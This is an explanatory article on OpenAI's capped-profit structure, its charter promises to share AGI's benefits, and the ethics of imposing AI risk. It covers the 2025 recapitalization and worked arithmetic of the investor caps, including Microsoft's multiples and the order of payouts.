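# OpenAI's profit cap and its promise to share the benefits of AI

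## What OpenAI promised and why the promise bears on risk

OpenAI is an American artificial intelligence company, best known for ChatGPT, the chatbot it launched in 2022. It began in December 2015 as a charity. In 2019 it took on investors but capped what they could earn, and it assigned everything above the cap to the charity. In October 2025 it abolished the cap and gave its investors and employees ordinary stock. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls the business, a public benefit corporation named OpenAI Group. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation held 26% of the stock when the change took effect, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%.

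OpenAI's stock does not yet trade on an exchange. The company filed confidentially for a public listing in June 2026, and CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* put its value at $852 billion. By September its chief executive, Sam Altman, had pushed the listing back to 2027, according to Garfinkle (2026) in *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*.

Through all these changes, OpenAI has kept promising that the gains from its most advanced technology will reach humanity at large. It has also warned, often on the same page, that the technology could do enormous harm. Together, these statements raise the ethical question of whether a company that endangers people wrongs them less if it also promises them a share of the proceeds.

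### A charity that needed investors

Altman and Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, were OpenAI's first co-chairs. Greg Brockman, an engineer, ran its technology, and Ilya Sutskever, a machine-learning researcher, ran its research. Donors committed $1 billion. OpenAI's founding statement (OpenAI, 2015) gave its goal as advancing digital intelligence to benefit humanity as a whole, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The founders argued that nobody could predict when human-level AI would arrive, so it would matter to have a leading laboratory that could put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interest. They thought it hard to fathom how much such AI could help society, and equally hard to imagine how much damage it could do if people built or used it wrongly.

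The founders also did not want Google, which answered to shareholders and owned DeepMind, then the leading AI laboratory, to develop AI first. *Not for Private Gain* (2025), an open letter from former OpenAI employees, legal experts and nonprofit representatives to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, reproduces a message that Altman wrote in 2015, before OpenAI was founded. Altman doubted that anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He suggested combining charitable ownership with private reward, in a project whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit and whose staff would earn what people earn at a successful startup.

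Much less money arrived than the donors had committed. OpenAI (2024) later counted $137 million in cash donations, less than a third of it from Musk, plus computing credits and discounts from Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Musk cut back his commitment in early 2018 and left the board; OpenAI's explanation was that Tesla's growing interest in AI gave him a conflict of interest. (He later sued over the company's restructuring. In May 2026 an advisory jury found that he had sued too late, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026).)

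Meanwhile, research was becoming more expensive. OpenAI had come to believe that progress depended as much on computing power as on clever ideas, and computing power was the resource a charity was least able to obtain. Many corporate laboratories belonged to companies with large cloud businesses and did not pay market rates for server time (Fortune, 2019), but OpenAI had no such parent company. By 2019, it estimated that building AGI would take on the order of $10 billion, more than seventy times the cash its donors gave. Altman said in 2023 that OpenAI had "tried and failed enough" to raise the money as a nonprofit.

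In March 2019 OpenAI (2019) therefore announced a for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI LP, under the control of the nonprofit's board. Investors and employees could earn a return up to a limit, which for the first investors was 100 times the sum they put in. The nonprofit owned whatever came in above the limits. The subsidiary raised a little over $100 million in its first round and then $1 billion from Microsoft. (The $10 billion estimate did not last either. In a letter to employees that OpenAI (2025) published that May, Altman put the need at hundreds of billions of dollars, and perhaps eventually trillions.)

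### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, has no single agreed definition. OpenAI's charter, the statement of principles it published in 2018, defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This means software that can do most paid jobs better than people can, without someone directing each step. Ownership matters because whoever owned such a system could sell work that a large part of the labor force now does. Altman said in 2020 that a successful AGI project might capture all future value in the universe, and that no one group of investors ought to have it. The charter also contains OpenAI's broad promise to use any influence over AGI's deployment for the benefit of all.

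A nonprofit has no owners. It can charge for its work and take in more than it spends, but nobody may keep the surplus, which has to go to the purpose stated in its founding documents. For OpenAI's nonprofit, that purpose is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and the same documents exclude "the private gain of any person".

An ordinary company sells investors claims on its future profits. An investor who puts in $10 million and eventually receives $50 million has a return of five times the investment. Ordinary stock has no upper limit on this multiple. OpenAI's profit cap set one, and the 2019 structure reserved any returns beyond the cap (the excess) for the nonprofit.

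A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of other people the company affects. Shareholders own it and share in its profits as in any other company. OpenAI Group's purpose is the same as the nonprofit's. Anthropic and xAI, two of OpenAI's competitors, have also used this form.

In everyday speech, a risk is a situation in which something bad may or may not happen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) explains that specialists often use the word more narrowly, to mean the probability of the bad event multiplied by a measure of how bad it would be, often the number of deaths. On that measure, a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing eight billion people is a risk of eight million deaths. The everyday sense is more useful here because nobody has reliable probabilities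 to multiply. There is no record of past AGI projects from which to calculate a failure rate, as there is for a valve or an aircraft engine.

Risk imposition means exposing people to a chance of serious harm without their agreement. A climber on a dangerous route risks her own life, but a driver who speeds past a school imposes a risk on the children, even if they all get home safely.

### Dangers and shared gains in the same announcement

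OpenAI's March 2019 announcement contained both its promise and its warning. It opened with the promise that the company would pursue its mission mainly by attempting to "build safe AGI and share the benefits with the world". If OpenAI succeeded, it expected to create orders of magnitude more value than it would owe to investors and staff. It wanted most of that value, in money or in other forms, to benefit everyone, and it called the cap an important first step toward that goal.

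In a later passage on safety, OpenAI wrote that it was concerned about rapid change from AGI, and it gave three ways this could go badly. Machines might pursue goals that their operator had specified wrongly. Malicious people might subvert systems already in use. Or the economy might grow out of control without making human lives better. To avoid a race that would make safety hard to prioritize, the company was willing to merge with another organization that shared its values, even if its investors then received less money or none.

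If the economy grows but most people's lives do not improve, the gains have gone to too few people, and a company that gives away its excess profit helps address that problem directly. Sharing profit does nothing to correct a machine with the wrong goals, and could only compensate people for being exposed to that risk.

In *The OpenAI Mission*, a companion post on OpenAI's structure, Brockman and Sutskever compared AGI to a hyper-effective company, with benefits and risks on the same scale. They wrote that companies can improve lives but, without proper checks, also cut down rain forests and get children smoking. They wanted to deal with the dangers before AGI existed, because powerful systems are hard to change once they are in use. They described the mission as getting the benefits of AGI, mitigating the risks and making sure the benefits "accrue to all of humanity".

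Neither text contains the claim that sharing the benefits makes the danger acceptable. OpenAI came closest to it in its 2023 statement *Planning for AGI and beyond*. It acknowledged a serious risk of misuse, drastic accidents and social disruption, and said it would operate as if the risks were existential, meaning that they threaten humanity's survival or its long-term future. It then argued that because the upside was so great, it was neither possible nor desirable for society to stop developing AGI forever. This argument rests on the size of the benefits and does not depend on whether they are widely shared.

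Later in the same statement, OpenAI presented the profit cap mainly as a limit on its own recklessness. It wrote that the cap removed the incentive to chase value without bound and so "risk deploying something potentially catastrophically dangerous". It added in parentheses that the cap was of course also a way to share the benefits with society, but it did not present the shared money as payment to the people it was exposing to that danger.

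OpenAI has continued to make the promise and the warning together. In its 2026 statement *Built for broad benefit*, OpenAI promised to distribute the benefits of AI as widely as possible and described itself as "clear-eyed about the risks".

### The argument from shared benefits

The argument that connects the promise to the danger is therefore a reconstruction. OpenAI supplied the materials for it, and a defender of the company could put them together like this:

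1. A company that tries to build AGI exposes everyone to some chance of catastrophe.
2. The people it exposes have not agreed to this.
3. The company promises them a share of the gains if it succeeds.
4. Imposing a risk on people is less unfair if they also stand to gain from the activity that creates it.
5. So the exposure is fairer than it would be if the company's owners kept all the gains.

Many of the people who build these systems, though not all, think there is some chance of catastrophe. *Not for Private Gain* records that Altman and senior OpenAI employees joined hundreds of others in signing a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, in which 38% of respondents gave at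 least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if someone develops AI that outperforms humans at every task. It also cites Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner whom OpenAI had listed as an adviser in 2015, who put the chance of catastrophe at 20%. These are informed opinions, not measurements, but the argument needs only a chance too large to ignore. OpenAI noted in 2023 that some people in the field consider the risks fictitious, and said it would be delighted if they turned out to be right.

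The public's lack of agreement to the risk is easier to establish. Accepting ChatGPT's terms of service does not mean accepting a chance of extinction, and billions of people have never used ChatGPT. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that there should be public consultation on major decisions about AGI, but a company can consult people without getting their permission, and no company has a practical way to ask everyone alive.

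The ethical argument rests on the claim that giving people a share of the gains makes a risk imposed on them less unfair. Suppose two towns lie downwind of identical chemical plants, and neither town had a say in the matter. One plant sends all its profits to owners abroad, while the other pays for the local hospital and schools. The chance of a leak is the same in both places, yet people in the first town seem to have an additional complaint, which is that they carry the danger while someone else takes the reward. Sharing the profits answers that complaint but does not make a leak less likely.

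The conclusion is only that a developer that shares the gains treats people more fairly than one that does not. Someone could accept this and still think that neither should be building AGI. The stronger conclusion, that the developer may impose the risk, requires the further premise that sharing the gains, perhaps along with other safeguards, makes the exposure fair enough.

The people exposed to the risk, meanwhile, have a pledge, meaning a public statement of what a company will do for others, whether or not anyone can enforce it. The residents of the second town can already use their hospital, whereas OpenAI offered a share of profits that did not yet exist, from a technology nobody had built, under rules the company had largely written for itself. How much the pledge adds to the argument therefore depends on exactly what OpenAI committed to, and on whether anyone could hold it to that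 once large profits looked likely.

### Timeline

- **December 2015:** OpenAI starts as a nonprofit.
- **April 2018:** OpenAI publishes its charter.
- **March 2019:** OpenAI creates a for-profit subsidiary with capped returns.
- **2023:** The Economist reports a rule change that lets the cap rise.
- **December 2024:** OpenAI proposes to turn the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation.
- **May 2025:** OpenAI announces that the nonprofit will keep control and that ordinary stock will replace capped returns.
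- **October 2025:** OpenAI completes the recapitalization.
- **2026:** OpenAI files for a public listing, then postpones it to 2027.

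## What the charter's benefit language commits OpenAI to

OpenAI's charter is a short web page. It opens with the mission, which is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and then sets out four principles, headed "Broadly distributed benefits", "Long-term safety", "Technical leadership" and "Cooperative orientation". OpenAI presented it as a working document. In the month it appeared, Clark (2018), in *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*, told a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives that it "governs how we as an organization approach our mission". (Clark was OpenAI's strategy and communications director at the time.)

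In the charter's three sentences on benefits, OpenAI promises to use any influence it has over how AGI is deployed to "ensure it is used for the benefit of all", and not to enable uses that are harmful or "unduly concentrate power". It says its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". It also expects to need substantial resources, and promises to minimize conflicts of interest "that could compromise broad benefit".

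### What would count as a breach

In April 2018, when OpenAI was still entirely a nonprofit, it promised to ensure that AGI is used for the benefit of all. The verb "ensure" makes the promise sound strict because it covers the result as well as the effort. But the promise applies only once somebody has built AGI and OpenAI has some influence over its use, so nothing OpenAI did in 2018 or 2019 could have broken it.

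The phrase "the benefit of all" is also ambiguous. Suppose AGI puts a translator out of work and she gets nothing in return, while the world becomes much richer. If the phrase means that each person is better off, OpenAI has broken its promise to her. If it means that humanity gains on balance, OpenAI has kept the promise, and would have kept it even if a few hundred people took most of the gains. Nothing in the charter settles which reading is right.

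The promise is about how people use AGI, not about money, so a free chatbot or a new drug could count as keeping it. OpenAI tends to point to benefits of this kind. In its public policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) cited its user base as evidence of its commitment to accessible technology, saying it includes as many women as men and more people earning under $100,000 than over it. People who use ChatGPT for free get something of value, but no share of what OpenAI earns.

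The promise about power covers "AI or AGI", so it has applied since OpenAI published it. OpenAI would clearly breach it by supplying a system to a government that it knew would use the system to stay in office after losing an election. Most cases would be less clear, because "unduly" leaves OpenAI to judge how much concentration is too much. The wording also refers only to uses, so it may not cover the power OpenAI itself would gain by owning AGI. Outsiders would rarely see the evidence, because much of it is in private contracts. Not For Private Gain (2026), the group behind the 2025 open letter to the attorneys general, was still asking in September 2026 whether OpenAI's safety committee had reviewed the company's contract with the Pentagon.

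A fiduciary manages other people's affairs and has a legal duty to put their interests first, as a trustee does with a child's inheritance. Altman had expressed the same idea less formally in a 2017 interview, quoted in The Flaw's *Fiduciary Duties, Public Benefit, and Profits*, when he said that OpenAI wanted to be accountable only to "humanity as a whole". This is close to what the law already requires of a charity. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the beneficiaries of OpenAI's nonprofit are "all of humanity", and the state's attorney general represents them. The directors would breach the duty if they put investors' interests ahead of humanity's when the two conflicted. To know that they had, someone would need to see what the board considered and why it decided as it did.

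The promise about conflicts of interest is the easiest to check because it concerns who owns what and who votes on what. The charter promises only to "minimize" conflicts, but OpenAI announced specific rules with the capped-profit company in 2019. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a financial stake in the business at one time. Directors with a stake could not vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, including on decisions about payouts. To check compliance, the public would still need to know the directors' holdings and votes. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain reported that OpenAI had not disclosed the details of its current conflict-of-interest policy, and that two directors who joined that July run companies that are significant OpenAI customers.

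### No share, sum, date or recipient

The benefit passage contains no percentage, amount of money, deadline or identifiable group of recipients. Someone in Lagos could not use it to estimate what OpenAI owed her. By contrast, if a company promises 10% of its profits to a particular hospital every March, anyone with the accounts can check whether it paid.

OpenAI had a reasonable excuse for being vague. Even in 2019 it did not know how it would make money, and hoped to figure that out only after creating safe AGI, so it could hardly say how many dollars would go to whom. But it could have committed to a percentage, which works whatever the total turns out to be.

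The only number OpenAI gave was the profit cap, which limited first-round investors' returns to 100 times their investment. OpenAI did not say when the nonprofit would spend the excess, or on whom. Its goal was for "most of the value" to benefit everyone, which suggests more than half, but it counted non-monetary value too and gave no way to measure that.

OpenAI's later wording is no more specific. In June 2026 it wrote that everyone should have "an opportunity for a meaningful share in the prosperity AI creates". An opportunity for a share does not guarantee one, and OpenAI did not say how large a "meaningful" share would be.

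### The promise to stop competing

OpenAI was more precise in the charter's "Long-term safety" section. It worried that the last stages of AGI development could become a race without time for adequate precautions, so it committed to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". Critics and supporters call this the stop-and-assist commitment.

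If OpenAI stood aside for a rival, it might never earn the returns above the cap that it had offered to share. The charter allows for this, since OpenAI would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others build safe and beneficial AGI. In 2018, OpenAI therefore ranked that outcome above its own earnings, including those it meant to give away.

OpenAI would still judge whether a rival shared its values, took safety seriously and had a good enough chance of building AGI. But the trigger no longer looks remote. Not For Private Gain noted that Altman, in a 2026 interview, expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of that year. If he is right, OpenAI's closest rivals may well have a better-than-even chance of building AGI within two years. OpenAI could reply that none of them is ahead of it, or that it wrote the commitment for a single project with a clear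 lead, not for several companies at a similar stage. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI has given little public indication of how it regards the commitment today.

### The charter's legal standing

OpenAI's charter is a statement of the principles OpenAI uses to carry out its nonprofit's purpose. Taken alone, it is a policy that OpenAI wrote for itself and could change by editing a web page. It is separate from OpenAI's certificate of incorporation, although American lawyers often use the word "charter" for that kind of document, also called a company's articles, which legally creates the company. Delaware's Secretary of State received OpenAI's *Certificate of Incorporation* (2015) on December 8, 2015, more than two years before the charter appeared. The certificate sets the purpose that the nonprofit's directors must serve, and Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* argued for holding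 OpenAI to the certificate's plain text.

In 2019, OpenAI gave the charter more force by requiring every investor and employee to sign an agreement that the company's obligation to the charter came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". Not For Private Gain (2025) quoted the subsidiary's operating agreement, under which the subsidiary's duties to the mission and to the charter's principles "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit".

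This made the charter a useful defense against investors. If an investor had objected to OpenAI giving up revenue to spread the benefits of AI more widely, OpenAI could have pointed to the agreement the investor had signed. The charter was much less useful to members of the public who thought OpenAI was sharing too little, because they were not parties to that agreement and probably could not have relied on it.

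The charter survived the October 2025 recapitalization, but in a weaker position. Delaware's attorney general made it a condition that the new public benefit corporation use the charter's principles to execute the mission. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the corporation "will publish" the charter, which the memorandum describes as the principles the corporation will use. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) quotes a lawyer in the Delaware attorney general's office who called the charter "one of the key concessions that we got".

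The corporation's certificate of incorporation contains the mission but not the stop-and-assist commitment, and Not For Private Gain concluded that the commitment therefore does not legally bind the corporation. The California memorandum binds OpenAI but does little to stop it from changing the charter's wording. OpenAI needs the nonprofit's written approval to change the corporation's mission, and the nonprofit must give the California Attorney General 21 days' notice before consenting. The memorandum has no such rule for edits to the charter, which it identifies by web address. (The "PBC Delaware charter" whose amendments it mentions is the certificate of incorporation.) Delaware's attorney general is entitled to advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance", but it is unclear whether rewriting the charter would count as one.

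The bigger loss is that OpenAI has kept the benefit passage but no longer has a rule that puts it ahead of profit. Under the old operating agreement, the charter's principles came ahead of profit in everything the company did. Directors of the new corporation must consider only the mission on "safety and security issues". OpenAI has not published its interpretation of that phrase, but the distribution of profits would be hard to classify as a safety issue. On other matters, directors may weigh the mission against the interests of shareholders.

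### "Widely and evenly" in the tax filings

American charities briefly describe their mission in a yearly tax return. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) collects OpenAI's descriptions for 2016 to 2024. Willison points out that they have some legal weight, because the tax authority can use them to judge whether a charity is sticking to its mission and deserves its tax exemption.

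| Tax year | Main change in the description | Aim for distributing the benefits |
|---|---|---|
| 2016–2017 | Original: advance digital intelligence to benefit humanity as a whole, and share plans openly | "as widely and evenly distributed as possible" |
| 2018–2019 | Drops the sentence about openness and community | Same |
| 2020 | Drops "as a whole" after "humanity" | Same |
| 2021 | OpenAI will itself build general-purpose AI, and no longer just help the world build safe AI | Same |
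| 2022–2023 | Adds "safely" before "benefits humanity" | Same |
| 2024 | One sentence: ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity | None |

"Evenly" is a stricter standard than anything in the charter. If AGI earned its owners a trillion dollars and they sent one dollar to every person alive, they would have spread the benefits widely, and arguably broadly, but nowhere near evenly. The aim was qualified by "as possible", and OpenAI never said how it would measure it. Still, for eight years OpenAI told the tax authority that it cared how equal the shares were as well as how many people received one.

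The 2024 return became public in November 2025, just after the recapitalization. Gioino (2026) reported in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* that Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor at Tufts University, saw the changes as a sign that OpenAI was putting profit ahead of safety. There were six versions of the statement, so it changed five times, not six as in the headline. OpenAI explained that "the words and approach changed to serve the same goal".

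The explanation is somewhat persuasive because OpenAI had used the short sentence, which is the charter's own statement of the mission, alongside the longer tax description since 2018. The deletion is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI changed its mind in 2024. But anyone arguing that OpenAI owes the world an even distribution of benefits must now quote an old tax return instead of the latest one.

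### The 2026 principles

On April 26, 2026, OpenAI published a new list of five principles: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability (Altman, 2026). *Our principles* keeps and expands the charter's commitment on power. Altman promised to resist AI's potential to "consolidate power in the hands of the few" and wrote that key decisions about AI should be made through democratic processes, not just by AI labs.

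On universal prosperity, Altman wrote that OpenAI wants "a future where everyone can have an excellent life". He expects people to create most of the new value themselves, once they have easy-to-use AI and plenty of computing power. He thinks that for the prosperity to be widely shared, governments "may need to consider new economic models" and someone must build enough infrastructure to make AI much cheaper. OpenAI's own part is mostly to build AI and make it available, and any redistribution of money would be up to governments. Altman does mention the OpenAI Foundation's resources, but under resilience, as support for work on the new risks from AI.

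It may be better for governments to share out the gains from AI, because they can tax every AI company, not just OpenAI, and can be replaced by voters. OpenAI has said it will work with policymakers on an agenda that includes public wealth funds, changes to taxation and stronger safety nets. But a company commits itself to less by recommending that governments share the gains than by saying it will share its own.

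Altman left out the sentence about a fiduciary duty to humanity and, as Euronews (2026) pointed out in a comparison with the charter, the stop-and-assist commitment. The closest he came to that commitment was saying he expected periods when OpenAI would need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. That could mean a pause, but it does not mean helping a competitor finish first. By November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman presented commercial competition as driving progress and said it "helps prevent a concentration of power". The emphasis has clearly moved from the charter's, but the two need not contradict each other, since competition could both spread power and leave too little time for safety.

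It is unclear whether the charter or the newer principles take precedence. The charter, including its stop-and-assist commitment, was still on OpenAI's website in September 2026. Neither Altman's new principles nor OpenAI's page on its structure mentions it. In June OpenAI wrote that its work "is guided by five core principles", meaning the new ones. Yet the conditions OpenAI accepted from California and Delaware refer to the charter. Formally, the charter should probably take precedence where the two differ, but OpenAI seems to be following the new principles.

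### The right to change the implementation

In its March 2019 announcement, OpenAI wrote that it hoped the new structure would work until its mission was complete, but that "we may update our implementation as the world changes". It said it was committed to the mission "legally and personally" however the world changed. The cap was part of that structure, so OpenAI might update it too.

The warning may simply have been honest. OpenAI put it in the same post as the cap, where investors, employees and reporters could read it. The company was attempting something nobody had done, at a cost it could not predict, and its estimates of that cost later rose many times over. If it had sworn never to alter its financing, it might have had to choose between breaking its word and giving up. OpenAI had been similarly open in its charter, where it said it expected to publish less research as safety and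 security concerns grew. OpenAI (2025) drew the same distinction when it defended its restructuring to California's attorney general, saying that its structure had evolved while its mission had remained its "North Star".

OpenAI promised to keep its mission but left itself free to change the profit cap, and only the cap concerned how much anyone would receive. It could therefore raise, lower or abolish the cap and still sincerely say that it had kept its commitment. The new principles allow even more flexibility, because adaptability is now one of them. In the document that sets them out, Altman promised to be "transparent about when, how, and why our operating principles change", but he did not explain there why the fiduciary duty and the stop-and-assist commitment were missing.

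The warning was candid, but it meant the promise committed OpenAI to little, because OpenAI kept an open-ended right to revise the arrangement. It could have reserved the right to change the structure while guaranteeing a minimum, such as a fixed percentage of all future returns for the nonprofit under any structure. It could still have raised money in new ways, and the public would have had a figure to hold it to. Without such a minimum, the value of the promise depended on how the cap worked and who could change it.

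## How the profit cap worked

OpenAI organized its for-profit business, OpenAI LP, as a limited partnership, a legal form that many investment funds use. A general partner runs the business, while limited partners contribute money or work and share the profits without managing the business. The nonprofit became the general partner of OpenAI LP, and investors and employees became the limited partners.

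The nonprofit also supplied most of what the partnership started with. According to Ithildin's *Musk v Altman*, which summarizes the record in Musk's lawsuit, the nonprofit handed over its employees and substantially all of its intellectual property. In return, it received two claims on future profits, one to a fixed sum and the other to the excess, with no upper limit. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified as an expert for Musk, said that the 2023 terms valued the nonprofit's intellectual property at $60.8 million and set the fixed sum at $6.08 billion (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*). This is 100 times the valuation, the same multiple that the first outside investors got. The valuation was less than half of the $137 million in cash that donors had given.

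OpenAI LP could distribute any revenue left after costs to its partners. Investors and employees would receive these distributions until each reached the limit in their own agreement, and from then on the nonprofit would receive everything. A limited partner was therefore somewhat like a lender, whose claim ends when the borrower has paid in full.

Microsoft's $1 billion investment in July 2019 limited the nonprofit's control. An internal OpenAI memo from that June, which the technology news site GeekWire found in court filings, gave Microsoft approval rights over "Major Decisions", including distributions to partners and changes to the company's structure. These decisions needed the consent of limited partners who had contributed most of the capital, and Microsoft had contributed 85% of it. Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive, testified in 2026 that the company had never rejected a request,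 according to GeekWire. But Microsoft could block a change to the caps that hurt its interests. The public had no such right, although the nonprofit held the profits above the caps on its behalf.

### A separate cap for each investor

OpenAI negotiated a separate cap in advance with each limited partner, and the 100x multiple applied only to the first round. Investors in that round included the venture capital firm Khosla Ventures and the charitable foundation of LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman. OpenAI expected later investors to get lower multiples as it made progress.

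OpenAI described the 100x cap as "commensurate with the risks in front of us". Suppose an investor thinks a venture has a 1% chance of success and will otherwise lose all her money. To break even on average, she needs to receive 100 times her investment if it succeeds. If the chance of success rises to one in six, she needs only six times her investment. (Both figures ignore the years she has to wait.) Lower multiples for later investors were therefore a normal consequence of lower risk, and did not necessarily mean that OpenAI was becoming more generous to the public.

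A return of 100 times is very high but not unheard of. Irpan's *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing*, written the day after the announcement, compared it to the return from investing early in a really good startup, though not a "stupidly amazing" one. So the first investors gave up only possible gains beyond what a very successful startup investment usually pays.

### What the nonprofit would receive

Each investor's capped claim is the sum invested multiplied by the agreed multiple. The nonprofit's excess is whatever OpenAI distributes beyond the total of those claims:

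E = max(0, D − (I₁ × m₁ + I₂ × m₂ + … + Iₙ × mₙ))

E is the excess, D is total distributions over the company's life, I is the amount an investor put in, and m is that investor's multiple. The excess cannot fall below zero, because the nonprofit does not have to top up investors who receive less than their caps. For simplicity, the formula leaves out the nonprofit's own fixed claim and treats employees as investors.

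In an example with invented figures, early backers invest $10 million with returns capped at 100 times their investment, so they can receive up to $1 billion. A technology company then invests $1 billion with a 20x cap and can receive up to $20 billion. Later investors put in $10 billion with a 6x cap and can receive up to $60 billion. Together, the investors can receive up to $81 billion.

| Total distributions | Investors receive | Nonprofit receives | Nonprofit's share |
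|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | $50 billion | Nothing | 0% |
| $81 billion | $81 billion | Nothing | 0% |
| $100 billion | $81 billion | $19 billion | 19% |
| $162 billion | $81 billion | $81 billion | 50% |
| $1 trillion | $81 billion | $919 billion | 91.9% |

Under such a cap, the public receives almost all the money if the company is extremely successful, but almost none if it does only well enough to delight most investors. If the company distributes $50 billion, the investors in the example get back about four and a half times the $11 billion they put in, and the nonprofit gets nothing. The nonprofit receives most of the money only if total distributions are more than twice the capped claims.

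The 100x multiple, the only one OpenAI announced, accounts for just $1 billion of the $81 billion in claims. The much lower 6x multiple accounts for $60 billion because it applies to a far larger investment. Each further $1 billion raised at 6x adds $6 billion in claims that come before the nonprofit's. An outsider would have needed to know every investment and every multiple to estimate when the nonprofit would start to receive the excess. OpenAI could fairly reply that it might never have made large profits without the new money, in which case a low threshold would have been worthless.

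The example also shows how the nonprofit could receive most of the money on average and still be likely to receive nothing. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the company distributes $50 billion and a 10% chance that it distributes $1 trillion. Distributions then average $145 billion, and the nonprofit's share averages $91.9 billion, or 63% of the total. OpenAI could honestly say that it expected, in the statistical sense, most of the money to go to the nonprofit, even though there was a 90% chance that the nonprofit would receive nothing.

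### Microsoft's caps

When Microsoft invested in 2019, OpenAI said that Microsoft was not part of the first round but declined to disclose Microsoft's cap (Kahn, 2019, *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands*). The figures became public through Musk's lawsuit. Heath's *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* quotes a filing by Musk's lawyers that gives a multiple for each of Microsoft's three investments and states that OpenAI agreed, at Microsoft's request, to leave the 2019 multiple out of the public announcement.

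| Investment | Amount | Multiple | Most Microsoft could receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $1 billion | 20x | $20 billion |
| 2021 | $2 billion | 6x | $12 billion |
| 2023 | $10 billion | 6x | $60 billion |
| Total | $13 billion | About 7x | $92 billion |

The numbers from Musk's lawyers fit those from other sources, although the lawyers wanted to make the terms look bad. In January 2023, Fortune (2023) saw deal documents that put Microsoft's maximum at $92 billion. GeekWire reported that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, gave its board the same figure that month in a memo, which Musk's lawyer showed the court in 2026. All these are starting figures, because the 2023 agreement let the caps rise by 20% a year from 2025.

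In his testimony, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, confirmed the numbers but objected to treating the $92 billion as assured, saying the return could just as easily have been zero. The investment was risky. According to the documents Fortune saw, OpenAI projected a loss of more than $508 million for 2022. Microsoft was also committing scarce computing power that its own AI teams could have used.

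### Who would get paid first

The order of payment mattered almost as much as the caps, because a claim near the back of the line may never receive anything. Fortune's account of the documents, together with a report by the news site Semafor that Fortune (2023) summarized, gives this order for the 2023 deal:

1. Investors known as "first close partners" would get back the money they had put in. (Fortune could not tell whether this meant Khosla Ventures and Hoffman's foundation or some later group.)
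2. Microsoft would take 75% of profits until it had recovered its own investment.
3. Microsoft would then take 49% of profits, other investors 49%, and the nonprofit 2%.
4. Once everyone had reached their caps, the nonprofit would take all the rest.

The nonprofit's 2% share seems to have been how it would collect its fixed claim. Schizer testified that OpenAI needed to make $275 billion to pay everyone's claims in full, and the nonprofit's $6.08 billion is 2.2% of that. He noted that Microsoft would receive about fifteen times as much as the nonprofit, and asked whether Microsoft's contribution was really fifteen times as important. The comparison leaves out the excess over $275 billion, which belonged to the nonprofit alone and which OpenAI regarded as the point of the structure. But it is accurate for the money up to that amount.

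Under these terms, the nonprofit would have done only slightly better from ordinary success than in the invented example. If OpenAI had distributed $50 billion in profits, Microsoft would have taken 75% of about the first $17 billion to recover its $13 billion. The nonprofit's 2% of the remaining $33 billion would have been less than $700 million.

### How OpenAI capped employees, and what it kept private

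OpenAI offered its staff "startup-like equity" with a capped return, but how it calculated an employee's cap is unclear. Its 2019 announcement gave no multiple for employees. An investor's cap was a multiple of the money invested, but most employees contributed work instead. OpenAI could have assigned each grant a starting value and multiplied that, as it did with the nonprofit's intellectual property.

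In November 2023, after the board fired Altman, Microsoft was preparing to hire most of OpenAI's staff. OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, estimated that paying them for their equity would cost $25 billion, or $29 billion with the vested shares of Sutskever, one of the founders, according to text messages quoted by Heath.

Employees could sometimes sell their interests to outside investors. In a sale that OpenAI was arranging in January 2023, the buyers could eventually have received up to $150 billion, according to the documents Fortune saw. Buyers can only acquire what the sellers own, so this figure probably covers the claims of employees as a group, perhaps along with some others. If so, employees and the people who bought from them held the largest block of capped claims, well above Microsoft's $92 billion. The nonprofit would then have had to wait longer for OpenAI to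 finish paying employees and their buyers than to finish paying Microsoft, although discussion of the cap has mostly been about Microsoft.

The known claims add up to slightly less than Schizer's total of $275 billion. Microsoft's $92 billion, the $150 billion and the nonprofit's $6 billion make $248 billion. First-round investors put in a little over $100 million, which at 100x adds at least $10 billion. Other investors presumably held the remaining $17 billion or so. Musk's lawyers gave $261 billion as the total for outside investors. The finance columnist Matt Levine estimated that the old caps went up to about $272 billion, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*. These totals are close enough that the nonprofit's threshold before the yearly increases was very likely between $250 billion and $280 billion.

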